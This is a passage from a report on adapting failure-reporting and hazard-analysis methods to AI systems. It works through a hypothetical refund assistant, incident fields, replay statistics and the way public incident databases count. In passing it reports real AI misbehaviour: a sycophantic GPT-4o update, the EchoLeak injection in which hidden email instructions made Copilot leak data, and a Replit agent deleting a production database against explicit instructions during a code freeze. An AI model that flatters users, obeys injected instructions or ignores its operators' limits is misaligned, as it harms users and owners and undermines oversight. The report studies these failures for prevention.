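Companies often ask programmers at which stage of development a defect arose. Chillarege and colleagues object that the answers are opinions. The programmer has to guess at events that may have happened months earlier in another department, and the answer depends on how the company divides up its work. But a programmer who has just added a missing check knows what the repair was, so that is the time to record the defect type.

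Analysts then match each defect type to a development stage. A function defect points to high-level design, even if nobody finds it until the last test, and a timing defect points to low-level design.

The second main label is the *trigger*, the condition that allowed the defect to surface, such as a heavy workload, recovery from a crash or a new kind of hardware. Whoever diagnoses the failure can record the trigger before a programmer has found the defect. Triggers reveal gaps in testing. If customers often run into defects under heavy load but testers rarely do, the tests probably don't include enough load. IBM also recorded severity, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the effect on the customer, such as poor performance or difficult installation. Further attributes, such as the project and the tools, let analysts compare groups.

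The mix of defect types should change predictably as a product matures, so it is more informative than any single type. Function defects should turn up early and have almost disappeared by system test, the late stage when testers try the whole product. Suppose inspectors find many function defects in the design, and testers find few when they check individual functions but many in system test. Chillarege and colleagues would conclude that the design still has problems and that testers probably missed them during the function test.

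They tried the method on an IBM software component, dividing its development into four periods, the last three of about six months each. In the final period, which roughly matched system test, the number of defects almost doubled and function defects grew to almost half of the total. This suggested that the design needed another review rather than more intensive testing. But the researchers had picked the component because they already knew its development had gone badly. The result shows that the classification would have given a warning in this case, but not how often it would give the same warning about a healthy project.

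In field reports on IBM's MVS operating system, boundary conditions (values at the edge of what the code allows) were the most common trigger for defects that corrupted the main memory. Timing triggered only 12.4% of these defects, although many people had believed it was the main trigger and that testing many hardware configurations was therefore sensible. The researchers concluded that inspecting the code for boundary conditions would find many more of the defects for the same money or less.

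Recording the labels took IBM between less than a minute and four minutes per defect, and some of its training courses took three hours. Chillarege and Prasad (2002), in *Test and Development Process Retrospective*, later used triggers to look for the probable cause of delays during testing. *Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification* adapts ODC to mobile robots, whose developers sometimes fixed a defect quickly, forgot it and then met it again because nobody had properly recorded the cause.

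The engineering association IEEE had a standard for the same purpose, IEEE 1044, *Classification for Software Anomalies* (2009). It provides a common vocabulary and a core set of attributes for failures and defects, so that different organisations can compare their data. It works with any development process model, and IEEE expects users to adapt the attribute values to their own process. ODC is more ambitious, because its defect types are supposed to show which part of the process needs attention. IEEE has listed its standard as inactive since March 2020.

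### How the loop fails

Many investigations end with "no fault found". For example, a customer returns a kettle because the lid opened. A technician pours cold water from it twenty times, the latch holds, and the kettle goes back to the customer. But the latch may slip only when steam has softened it, and a test with cold water would miss that.

Hecht calls a failure an *unverified failure* if investigators can't tell whether the product or the test equipment caused it, usually because the symptoms have vanished. It needs more scrutiny than an ordinary failure because it may happen again after launch. Investigators should estimate how likely it is to recur and how bad that would be, and they may decide to replace every part that could have caused it. The kettle technician can't do all this for each returned kettle, but can at least write "not reproduced" instead of "no fault" and keep the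 serial number on file.

Teams also close reports before anyone has verified the fix, as the kettle factory did when it closed the ticket after correcting the mould. The Reliability Analysis Center's primer partly allows this. It treats a report as ready to close once the team has identified a sound fix and planned how to introduce it, but it also calls for the closed report to state how effective the fix was. Hecht is stricter and wants the board's records to include a successful retest of the repaired item.

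A retest can also be too short. Suppose the thermostats fail at random, once every 2,500 hours on average, and the team tests a new version for 2,500 hours. If the new version is no more reliable, it still has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. The team would need to test for about 7,500 hours to reduce that chance to 5%.

Recording "human error" as the root cause can leave out other causes, but it is tempting because it ends the investigation and the company only has to remind the employee. In Hecht's example of a bad solder joint, the technician may have lacked training, but the design may also have made the joint hard to see, or the soldering iron may have been faulty, and retraining the technician would fix neither the design nor the iron.

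The label can even keep a failure from the people who should review it. Under one of Hecht's criteria, a board reviews a failure that occurs in a formal test if the first investigation has not traced it to the test equipment, the procedure or operator error. A team that writes "operator error" may therefore avoid a board review, though Hecht asks for corrective action when an incorrect test procedure caused the failure.

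The refund shop will also be tempted to enter "employee error" as the cause when an employee approves a 480-euro refund for a coffee machine that is past its return period. It should first find out whether the approval screen showed the purchase date and how many requests the employee had to check that hour. If the screen left out the date, the next employee will probably make the same mistake.

### Four shared assumptions

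FRACAS and ODC both depend on someone being able to identify the part that failed. An engineer investigating a failed kettle narrows the search to the lid and then to the latch, and a programmer chooses a defect type based on the code that the repair changed. If nobody can identify the faulty part, the part number stays blank and there is no repair to classify.

They also assume that the part stays the same from one report to the next. Four thermostat failures in 10,000 hours are a meaningful rate only if all the thermostats have the same design. A manufacturer that changes the design can issue a new part number and start a new count, but a customer who doesn't know about the change will combine failures of the old and new designs.

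Engineers must also be able to reproduce the failure, or at least find physical traces of it. Otherwise they can't verify it and have trouble showing that a fix has removed it. Both methods can still work when some faults are intermittent, as long as most failures are repeatable.

Finally, a fix should change only what it targets, although no fix does so completely. A stronger latch on a kettle, for example, may be so stiff that people stop closing the lid. In software, Chillarege and colleagues note that an error early in a program can hide defects in the code that would run after it, so a correct repair may increase the number of reported failures. But engineers can usually work out which other parts a change could affect and retest them.

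A system built around a hosted language model can violate all four assumptions, though they are reasonable for a kettle and for most ordinary software.

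## Describing an AI failure that has no faulty component

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure with no faulty component to record. An AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has separate tools for listing events, changing them and sending email. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

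A technician who tested the three tools separately would find nothing wrong with any of them. The harm came from information passing from the calendar through the model into an email.

### Testing the four assumptions

FRACAS and ODC assume that someone can identify the faulty part, that the part stays the same between reports, that the failure will happen again under test, and that a fix changes little else.

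The calendar agent has no faulty part to identify. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that the surroundings and the state of a system can combine to cause a loss even when every component in a control loop operates properly. The refund assistant's answers likewise depend on the model's entire input, including the system prompt, the retrieved policy passages, the order details and the customer's messages. Suppose it refunds a late return after a long complaint about a broken lamp. A shorter complaint, a different prompt or a different passage might have prevented the refund, but none of the original inputs is faulty in the way a short latch is.

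A hosted model can also change over time. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have done damage together. A customer who logged every failure under "GPT-4o" would have combined failures from two versions of the model in one failure rate.

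OpenAI meant the update to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, but it also affected other behavior. Ezell and colleagues cite other research in which edits to a model lowered its scores on several benchmarks. Similarly, a new model for the shop that no longer refunds late returns might start refusing valid ones, and a tester who tries only late returns would miss that.

Whether a failure recurs in a rerun often depends on chance. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) cites a growing literature in which the same prompts produce highly variable outputs over repeated runs. A technician who reruns a conversation once and gets the right answer therefore learns very little about the failure.

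Some official forms still reflect the older assumptions. As Sidhu and colleagues note, the European Commission's reporting template identifies a system by its EU database number, serial or batch number, and software and firmware versions. The model's version would be useful in a report on the refund assistant, but the system prompt and the policy store matter just as much, and the shop can change either in an afternoon.

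### Listing the ways a task can fail

If the shop does an FMEA of the refund assistant component by component, it will soon come to the row "model: gives wrong output". The effect could be almost anything, and the row doesn't help the shop decide what to do about it.

Rows for process steps work better here. The team lists what the assistant has to do and asks how each task could go wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version called AI-FMEA, which connects each failure mode to its causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that could prevent or limit it. The causes can lie in data, models, tools, people, organisations, attackers or governance. Three rows for the refund assistant, assuming a return period of 30 days, might read:

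| Task | Failure mode | Possible causes | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the return period | Treats a late return as valid | Old policy passage retrieved; customer's date used instead of the order date; days miscounted | Refund more than 30 days after purchase | Refund tool rejects late returns unless an employee overrides it |
| Pay the refund | Pays twice | Tool times out and the model tries again; customer has two chats open | Two payments for one order | Refund tool never pays out more than the order's price |
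| Explain a refusal | Cites a rule the shop doesn't have | Nothing relevant retrieved; old rule in the prompt | Quoted rule missing from the policy store | Reply includes a link to the policy |

The failure modes describe behaviour, so they still make sense after the vendor replaces the model. The occurrence ratings are less likely to remain accurate, so the team should redo them. Each row can hold several causes because the team may never find out which one was responsible. The control in the first row works for all three causes listed there.

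*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapted FMEA to hospital discharge summaries written by a language model. Eight experts drew up a list of failure modes, 14 in the final version, and the researchers adapted the ratings for occurrence, severity and detectability to five-point scales. Reviewers then independently marked up 36 summaries based on the records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals. Their agreement improved over two rounds, reaching moderate to substantial levels on which failure modes were present and good levels on severity and detectability. The method scored 79.2 out of 100 for usability.

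This suggests that reviewers can learn to apply such categories consistently, which is encouraging if several people will write in the same log. But four patients is a very small sample, and agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their ratings predict harm.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used FMEA to sort failures after monitors had detected them. They ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on 120 sets of synthetic documents, some of which contained deliberate errors. The monitors' findings received severity levels adapted from the US military scale. Fixed rules then sent 10,210 marginal findings to automated tracking and 243 critical ones to people, which cut the number of findings people had to investigate by a factor of 43.

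The trial can't show that the rules behind that saving would have sent the important errors to a person, because the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with deliberate errors from clean ones. Defects in the connections between the agent's stages masked the difference. Most of the researchers work for a vendor, Reins AI.

Their measurements of variation are more useful for an incident log. They divided the standard deviation of the monitors' results by the mean, which gives zero if every run is the same. A gap between two stages of the agent scored 0.00, defects within single stages scored 0.02, and consequences that showed up only in comparisons between runs scored 1.25. The log should record whether a failure occurs in every run, because one that does is a good candidate for ordinary debugging, even in a system built around a language model.

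### Recording unsafe actions with STPA

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to the actions that could cause it, even if no component fails. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages.

In STPA, the team first lists the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The team then negates each hazard to get a constraint. For example, if the hazard is that the assistant pays for returns that aren't due, the constraint is that the assistant must not pay for those returns.

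Next, the team maps each controller, which can be a person, a team, a program or a model, and what it controls. At the shop, the support manager controls the model through the system prompt, the model controls payments through the refund tool, and an employee controls larger refunds by approving or rejecting them. The map also shows the feedback each controller receives, such as the purchase date from the order tool.

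The team then takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities:

| How the action could be unsafe | Model issues a refund | Employee approves a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Buyer returns a broken lamp in time and gets nothing | Request sits in the queue until the buyer gives up |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Lamp is past its return period | Coffee machine is past its return period, but the screen doesn't show the date |
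| Wrong time or order | Payment goes out before the order tool has returned the purchase date | Employee approves before the warehouse has checked the parcel |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable to a single payment | Approval lasts for the whole chat and covers a second order |

Finally, the team writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

An incident record can use the format of STPA's third stage. In the first section's example, the assistant wrongly refunded a lamp although its inputs were correct. An STPA-style entry for this incident would read: "Model issued a refund for an order past its return period, after receiving the correct purchase date." The entry states the action and the context that made it unsafe, so whoever writes it doesn't need a theory about what happened inside the model.

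The entry also suggests a repair. The refund tool pays without checking the date because the shop relied on the model to do that. A date check in the tool would enforce the constraint, and a tester could verify it as easily as the safeguards in H-01. The shop could add this check and stop the losses without learning why the model made the mistake.

Doshi and colleagues extend this analysis into rules that software can enforce. They begin with the people affected and what each values. The calendar user values privacy and the user's colleagues value prompt notice, so the possible losses are a leak and a delay. One rule blocks private data from reaching the email tool, and another requires an email to every attendee immediately after a change. Clearly safe actions need no confirmation, but ambiguous or high-stakes ones need the user's consent. A program outside the agent would check each tool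 call before it runs.

To apply such rules, the program needs information about what is private. Doshi and colleagues therefore want every tool labelled with what it can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. They tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for sequences of events that violate a rule. Alloy quickly found a leak in the model without the rules. Once the rules were added, it found none within the limits of the search, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. The test used a model of the agent rather than a running agent, and the protection depends on somebody having labelled the appointment as private.

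Evidence that STPA prevents incidents in practice is thin. Mylius cites a Google pilot on service reliability, not AI, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That estimate was made in hindsight. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that the steps of STPA carried over readily to three real AI cases. It presents a guideline based on those steps, called PHASE, which was tried with students in a graduate course. The trial helped improve the guideline but couldn't show whether it reduces harm.

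The main objection to FMEA and STPA is that they are labour-intensive and need experienced specialists. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) give these as reasons why software teams rarely adopt either method for products with machine learning. They propose that language models do part of the analysis while people oversee the critical steps.

Such a tool needs analysing too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and identified hazards such as a model call that nobody logs and two documents that come from different model versions without any warning. A small team may do better to analyse one control action by hand. Mylius notes that a team can start with its most important losses, and for the refund assistant the obvious first action to analyse is "issue a refund".

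### Looking for several causes

A date check would stop late refunds, but the shop still needs to investigate why the model issued one, since the same weakness might affect other decisions. Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for this, based on methods that trace accidents through a chain of organisational and human causes. It has three categories:

| Category | Where to look | Possible factor in the lamp case | Records needed |
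|---|---|---|---|
| System factors: features that stay the same across uses | Training data and feedback; learning methods; system prompt; scaffolding | Training rewarded agreeable answers | System documentation; change logs; scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factors: conditions of this particular use | Task definition; tools; information | Customer claimed that an employee had promised an extension | User's messages; retrieved passages; tool versions, state and errors |
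| Cognitive errors: observable flaws in carrying out the task | Observation; understanding; decision-making; action execution | Model's reply miscounted the days since purchase | Responses and actions; reasoning traces |

*Scaffolding* is the code that prepares the model's inputs, handles its outputs and connects it to tools. A *reasoning trace* is text that some models generate while working towards an answer. Traces and the record of responses and actions can both provide evidence for all three categories. But Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer, so the shop should treat it as a clue.

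The term "cognitive error" describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. The record should also describe only visible behaviour. For example, "The reply counted 47 days as 27" is better than "The assistant got confused about dates" because someone else can check it.

The categories can overlap, and an investigator should record every factor the evidence supports because different people can act on different factors. In this case, the vendor could change the training, and the shop could require written proof of any promised extension.

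Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The system factor was scaffolding that caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, and the contextual factor was an inbox that accepted an attacker's email. Ezell and colleagues couldn't determine which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Activity logs and reasoning traces might have helped identify the error, but they weren't public.

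*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the meetings at which hospitals review cases that went badly. It works through five illustrative cases, including one in which an AI system relied on an erroneous source and missed the danger of confusing daily with weekly doses of methotrexate. Even without system logs, reviewers can describe what the system did wrong, find the weak points in the clinical process and assign corrective actions. Similarly, the shop could decide to add a date check to the refund tool using only the customer's chat and the payment record.

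### Keeping component records for real components

Some failures of AI systems do have a faulty part. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to a company statement that Ezell and colleagues cite, the cause was a modification to the system prompt. Prompts have versions, so an engineer can compare the new one with the old one and restore the old one.

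Tools, data stores and permissions also have versions and owners, and their faults are often easy to reproduce. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists timeouts and changes in data formats among tool failures. Suppose the order tool starts giving dates in the American format, and the scaffolding reads 3 April as 4 March. The failure report from the previous section works well for this fault. Filing it under "unpredictable model behaviour" would leave the fault in place for every customer.

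In the trial by Boston and colleagues, integration defects masked everything else, which suggests checking these parts first, at least in a new system. The records can also be used to estimate a failure rate for each tool version, as they could for a thermostat.

Permissions need their own entries even though they don't break. If an agent deletes a file it should have left alone, the permission to delete worked as designed, but withholding it would have prevented the loss.

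The shop needs a rule for when to name a component as a cause. A sensible rule would require either that the fault appear when someone tests the component alone or that the failure stop when someone replaces only that component. Otherwise, the record should list the component only as involved. The record should also distinguish "no faulty component found" from "nobody has looked".

### A minimum description

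The methods above lead to a fairly short list of fields that fit almost any AI failure. Here is the list with the lamp as an example:

| Field | What to write | The lamp refund |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | What happened, without an explanation | Customer received 180 euros on 15 April for a lamp bought 47 days earlier; return period is 30 days |
| Conditions | What the user asked, and what information the system had | Customer said an employee had promised an extension; correct policy passage and purchase date were available |
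| Configuration snapshot | Versions and settings in force at the time | Vendor's February model; system prompt version 7; policy store of 14 April; refund tool version 2; default sampling settings |
| Action taken | The command that had the effect, and why it was unsafe | Model called the refund tool with the correct order number and amount, but the refund wasn't due |
| Safeguards | Which ones failed, held or didn't apply | Failed: instruction to check the return period. Held: payment only to the original method. Didn't apply: human approval, since the amount was below 200 euros |
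| Evidence | What exists and where | Full chat, retrieved passages, tool calls and payment record, saved on 16 April |
| Unknowns | What nobody has established | Why the model paid despite the correct date; whether an employee promised an extension |

Observed behaviour and action taken are separate because the same outcome can follow from different commands. The customer would also have received 180 euros if the model had used the wrong number while processing a refund for another order, but the fix would be different.

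The shop can take a *configuration snapshot* without copying the whole system. It can store each version of the prompt, tools and policy documents once and record only the version numbers with each conversation. It should save the retrieved passages word for word, because an editor may correct the policy store before anyone investigates. If the vendor identifies the model only by a name such as "latest", the shop should record that name and the date and mark the exact version as unknown.

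Safeguards and their versions belong in the snapshot as well. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives the example of a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities. An unchanged filter that worked with last year's model may be inadequate for this year's.

The evidence may not last long. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing all inputs and outputs of the model and the other components by default, along with timestamps, session identifiers and the state of each tool before, during and after its use. But they found in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements under which vendors stored nothing. If the shop first notices the lamp's refund in its monthly accounts, the vendor's copy may already be gone. The shop should keep its own logs and set aside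 the relevant ones as soon as someone opens a record.

Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve the organisational context, such as who approved a change and which risks that person assumed were acceptable. They caution that complete logs conflict with privacy, and that attackers can sometimes identify people in anonymised data. The shop can reduce the problem by keeping full chats for a fixed period, and longer only if they are under investigation.

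For initial incident reports, they propose marking each input as known, estimated or unknown. A blank field could mean that the question doesn't apply, that nobody asked it or that nobody could find the answer. Public records are often incomplete. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and marked missing information explicitly. Its sources contained too little information about tool privileges and the performance of safeguards to analyse either statistically. Only the organisation that runs a system can reliably record those details, and it has to do so at the time.

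### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database. According to Kumar and colleagues, it did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and despite repeated instructions to make no changes. They treat the data loss as real harm, so the event is an incident under any of the definitions discussed earlier.

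A company that runs a similar agent might want the case in its own log. Written from that summary alone, the entry would look like this:

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Agent deleted a live production database | Reported second-hand |
| Conditions | Code freeze in force; agent had received repeated instructions not to make changes | Reported second-hand |
| Configuration snapshot | Coding agent on Replit, July 2025 | Model, prompts, tool versions and settings unknown |
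| Action taken | A deletion during a code freeze | Exact command unknown |
| Safeguards | Instructions failed to prevent the deletion | Unknown whether any technical control enforced the freeze, and whether a backup limited the loss |
| Evidence | Entry AIR-2025-0061 in the Agent Incident Registry | Secondary source; logs not examined |
| Unknowns | Why the agent issued the command; what permissions it had; how much data was lost for good | To check against accounts from the user and Replit |

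"Unknown" here means the source doesn't establish the answer. The user or Replit may well know it, and the company should update the entry if it finds their accounts.

The most important gap is whether the code freeze existed only as an instruction or a technical control was supposed to enforce it. If it was only an instruction, the case resembles the refund assistant's system prompt instruction to confirm a customer's identity, and the remedy would be to remove the agent's ability to delete production data. If the agent got past a technical control, the control has a defect that a developer should find and repair. An entry that said only "agent ignored instructions" would not distinguish these cases.

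Before it knows the answer, the company can check whether its own agent has permission to delete a production database and whether anyone has recently restored one from a backup.

### Recording how often a failure repeats

When an output varies between runs, the record should include the number of replays, the number of failures and the configuration, rather than a yes/no field for reproducibility.

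Suppose the shop replays the lamp conversation 40 times and the assistant tries to issue the refund in three. Each replay starts in a new session from the saved snapshot, with a dummy refund tool that logs the request without paying anyone. The assistant must also receive the original date, because the current date would make the return even later. The shop sets the number of replays beforehand and counts a failure whenever the model calls the refund tool, even if its reply explains the policy.

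The observed failure rate is 3/40, or 7.5%. With so few replays, the true rate could be quite different. A common way to express the uncertainty is the *95% Wilson interval*. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of replays and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For the lamp, this gives an interval of about 2.6% to 20%. The simpler textbook interval would run from −0.7% to 15.7%, but a failure rate can't be negative.

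The first rerun showed nothing wrong, which is likely when a failure is this infrequent. If the true rate is 7.5%, a single replay will be clean 92.5% of the time, and 20 replays in a row will all be clean about 21% of the time. It takes 39 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Now suppose the support manager rewrites the system prompt, and the next 40 replays produce no failures. The true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7.2%, barely below the rate the shop observed before the change. This figure is the one-sided 95% upper bound, found by setting the chance of *n* clean replays, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the failure rate *p*.

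The comparison between the two sets is also weak. If the new prompt made no difference and three failures were distributed at random among the 80 replays, all three would be in the first 40 about 12% of the time.

To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 299 clean replays. The bound is approximately three divided by the number of clean replays, which gives 7.5% for 40 replays and 1% for 300. Replaying a short chat takes little compute, so 299 replays are usually feasible. If any of them fails, the shop has to count the failure and calculate a new bound.

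The date check in the refund tool is easier to verify than a new prompt because it is ordinary code, and a tester can try orders that are 29, 30 and 31 days old. That is another reason to prefer it. The shop can then use its replays to test what the tool can't check, such as whether the assistant gives the right reason for a refusal. Whichever fix it chooses, the shop should also replay some conversations in which the refund was due, in case the assistant now refuses those refunds.

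The results apply only to the configuration in the snapshot, so the shop needs new replays when the vendor replaces the February model. They also cover only one conversation, so the 7.5% failure rate for the lamp doesn't mean that 7.5% of all late returns get a refund. Other customers will make different arguments, some of them more persuasive.

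## Deciding what counts as one incident

A log can describe every failure well and still give a misleading total. Before anyone adds up the records, someone has to choose the *counting unit*, which is what each record represents. It could be a submitted report, an event, a campaign of connected events or a recurring problem.

Two cases from 2026 show how much the number of incidents depends on the unit counted. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had taken part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is one incident if each breach counts as one, but about 700 if each participating agent does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, which could be logged as 19 incidents, one per action, or as 10, one per affected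 run.

A failure rate makes sense only if the failures and the exposure use the same unit. If 10 of 122 runs contain a failure, the failure rate is 8.2%. Nineteen failed actions across those 122 runs is a valid average of 0.16 per run, but reading it as "16% of runs" would nearly double the failure rate. Runs are also the safer unit for statistics, because actions in the same run share a prompt and a history, so one may well lead to the next.

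Whoever keeps the log has to choose the unit before counting, since people who have already seen the numbers will be tempted to pick the unit that suits them. A developer would rather report one breach than the 700 a critic would prefer to report. Changing the unit later also makes it hard to compare figures from before and after the change. If the shop with the refund assistant counts complaints through June and events from July, and each event brings in two complaints on average, the monthly figure halves in July although the assistant is no better.

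### How four public databases count

Public databases of AI incidents differ in what counts as one incident. The main examples are the AI Incident Database, the Agent Incident Registry, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies).

| Database | Where entries come from | Who decides | What one entry stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
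| AI Incident Database | Contributors submit news articles, court filings, social media posts and other public sources | Human editors | A specific event or a traceable series of events |
| OECD monitor | A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles | Language models sort the clusters | An incident or a hazard |
| AIAAIC | Public sources | Human curators | An incident or a controversy |
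| Agent Incident Registry | Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other databases, security advisories and court records | One curator, with a second person checking | An event, a campaign, a coordinated advisory or a vulnerability |

In the AI Incident Database, each source becomes a *report*, and each event gets an *incident ID* and a short summary written by the editors. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, its notice becomes another report on the same incident. A lawsuit, a recall or an apology doesn't create a new incident either.

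Each incident has about four reports on average. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an MIT tracker that showed 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents in March 2026. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had 1,460 incidents by the middle of the year. Of the 5,866 submissions the database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some also search for them.

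Two further categories, issues (described earlier) and variants, keep the incident total from growing too fast. A *variant* is a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident, with substantially similar causes and harms. The editors introduced variants because one widely used system can fail many people in the same way, as when a translation program repeats an offensive mistake for everyone who enters the same phrase. If nobody knows which system was involved, the editors usually link the two incidents as "related" instead of calling one a variant. They can also give a repeated event its own incident ID if treating it as a variant would hide who was involved or how institutions responded.

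By mid-2026, the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It has over six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, even though the OECD defines an incident more narrowly. Automatic collection from the news probably explains part of the gap, and duplicates explain another part. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about the same event can become separate entries if they appear further apart. Many do, because lawsuits and analyses often follow an event by months or years.

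Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that combined several stories, three cases remained. For 2024, eight entries came down to one case. The press covered these cases and the resulting lawsuits heavily, so duplication is probably less severe for most other topics. Even so, the monitor's entries need to be checked before they are counted as separate events.

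Unlike the other three, AIAAIC includes controversies, so a public dispute about a system can count as one entry, as can an injury that a system caused.

### How the Agent Incident Registry merged its records

Kumar and colleagues published the most explicit account of merging. Their search produced 602 candidates. They linked candidates that shared an identifier, source or quotation, that matched on vendor and date, or that had similar titles. The curator reviewed every proposed link, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records in the September 2026 version. The registry's accompanying files show which candidates went into each record, so others can check the decisions. The registry excludes another 52 leads because the team could not retrieve a supporting source for them.

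Under the written rules, several reports of the same event become one record, and so does a campaign, however many malicious files it involves. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it become two records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of harm. EchoLeak, the weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier, has one record as a demonstrated exploit. If criminals used it against a company and somebody documented the damage, that attack could have a second record.

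Each record has a permanent identifier that is never reused, such as AIR-2025-0061 for the Replit database deletion. Other people cite these identifiers, so reassigning one to a different event would make existing citations point to the wrong event.

Not every record in the registry is an incident in this report's sense. Real people or organisations suffered a consequence in 184 of the 487 records, and most of the others concern vulnerabilities and demonstrations. Each record counts once, although the records differ widely in scale. One covers a demonstration in which outsiders' code ran on 16 people's machines without their consent, and another covers more than 30,000 downloads.

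Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest relevant to collection and coding. The company could benefit from a long list of attacks, so it helps that readers can inspect the merge decisions. A second reviewer checked all 487 records, but this is a weaker protection because the reviewer could see the curator's labels. The check therefore doesn't show whether two people working independently would have drawn the same boundaries.

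### Uncertain dates, composite stories and widespread harm

Rules like these work best for events with a clear beginning, end and victim. Paeth and colleagues describe what the editors of the AI Incident Database learned from cases that lack at least one of the three.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions, so the incident has no definite start. It has no definite end either, because the accusations left families with severe debts, and many children went into foster care. Editors of an incident log could record the whole scandal as one incident or the harm to each family as a separate incident. Paeth and colleagues see a tension between these two approaches.

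The database still needs one date for each incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the first of these that they can establish:

1. the date of the harmful event;
2. the date when harm first occurred in an ongoing episode;
3. the earliest identifiable event in a connected series;
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation;
5. the date of the first public report of harm;
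6. the publication date of the main source.

Under this scheme, an incident dated 2024 may have begun years earlier. A company can usually do better in its own log by recording a start date, an end date and how exact each one is. It should also record when it discovered the incident, since a long delay in discovery is itself a problem.

Composite stories combine several events in one account. The press often covers disinformation campaigns this way because they run for months on several platforms and keep changing. Paeth and colleagues had enough reporting on one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, to give it an incident ID, but they could record other Russian campaigns only as a whole. Reports that cover several road accidents also often lack the details needed to tell one crash from another. One entry, for example, concerns an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot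 after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

Under the October 2026 guide, a campaign can have an incident ID, and so can an event within it if that event has, for example, its own date, victim or consequence that people may want to look up. Editors shouldn't open a record for every post or image. Allowing both levels makes the database easier to search, but anyone who adds up the incident IDs will count some harm twice.

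Sometimes harm is spread so widely that nobody can identify a victim. Incident 348 concerns a report that YouTube recommended election fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to say whether any one viewer was harmed, but the effect on public debate could be serious. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the editors index such cases as incidents, but that these cases are among the hardest to compare with others. The current guide is stricter about evidence. A source that presents only a statistical disparity or a general risk, without identifiable events, belongs among the issues.

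A few composite entries can make up most of a total. In the AI Incident Database, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. A language model estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six entries were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composites. Two of the composites accounted for nearly the whole estimate, and one of them was based on OpenAI's figures for users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts. Neither 12 nor 110,025 is a sensible count of the people harmed.

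### Matching new reports automatically

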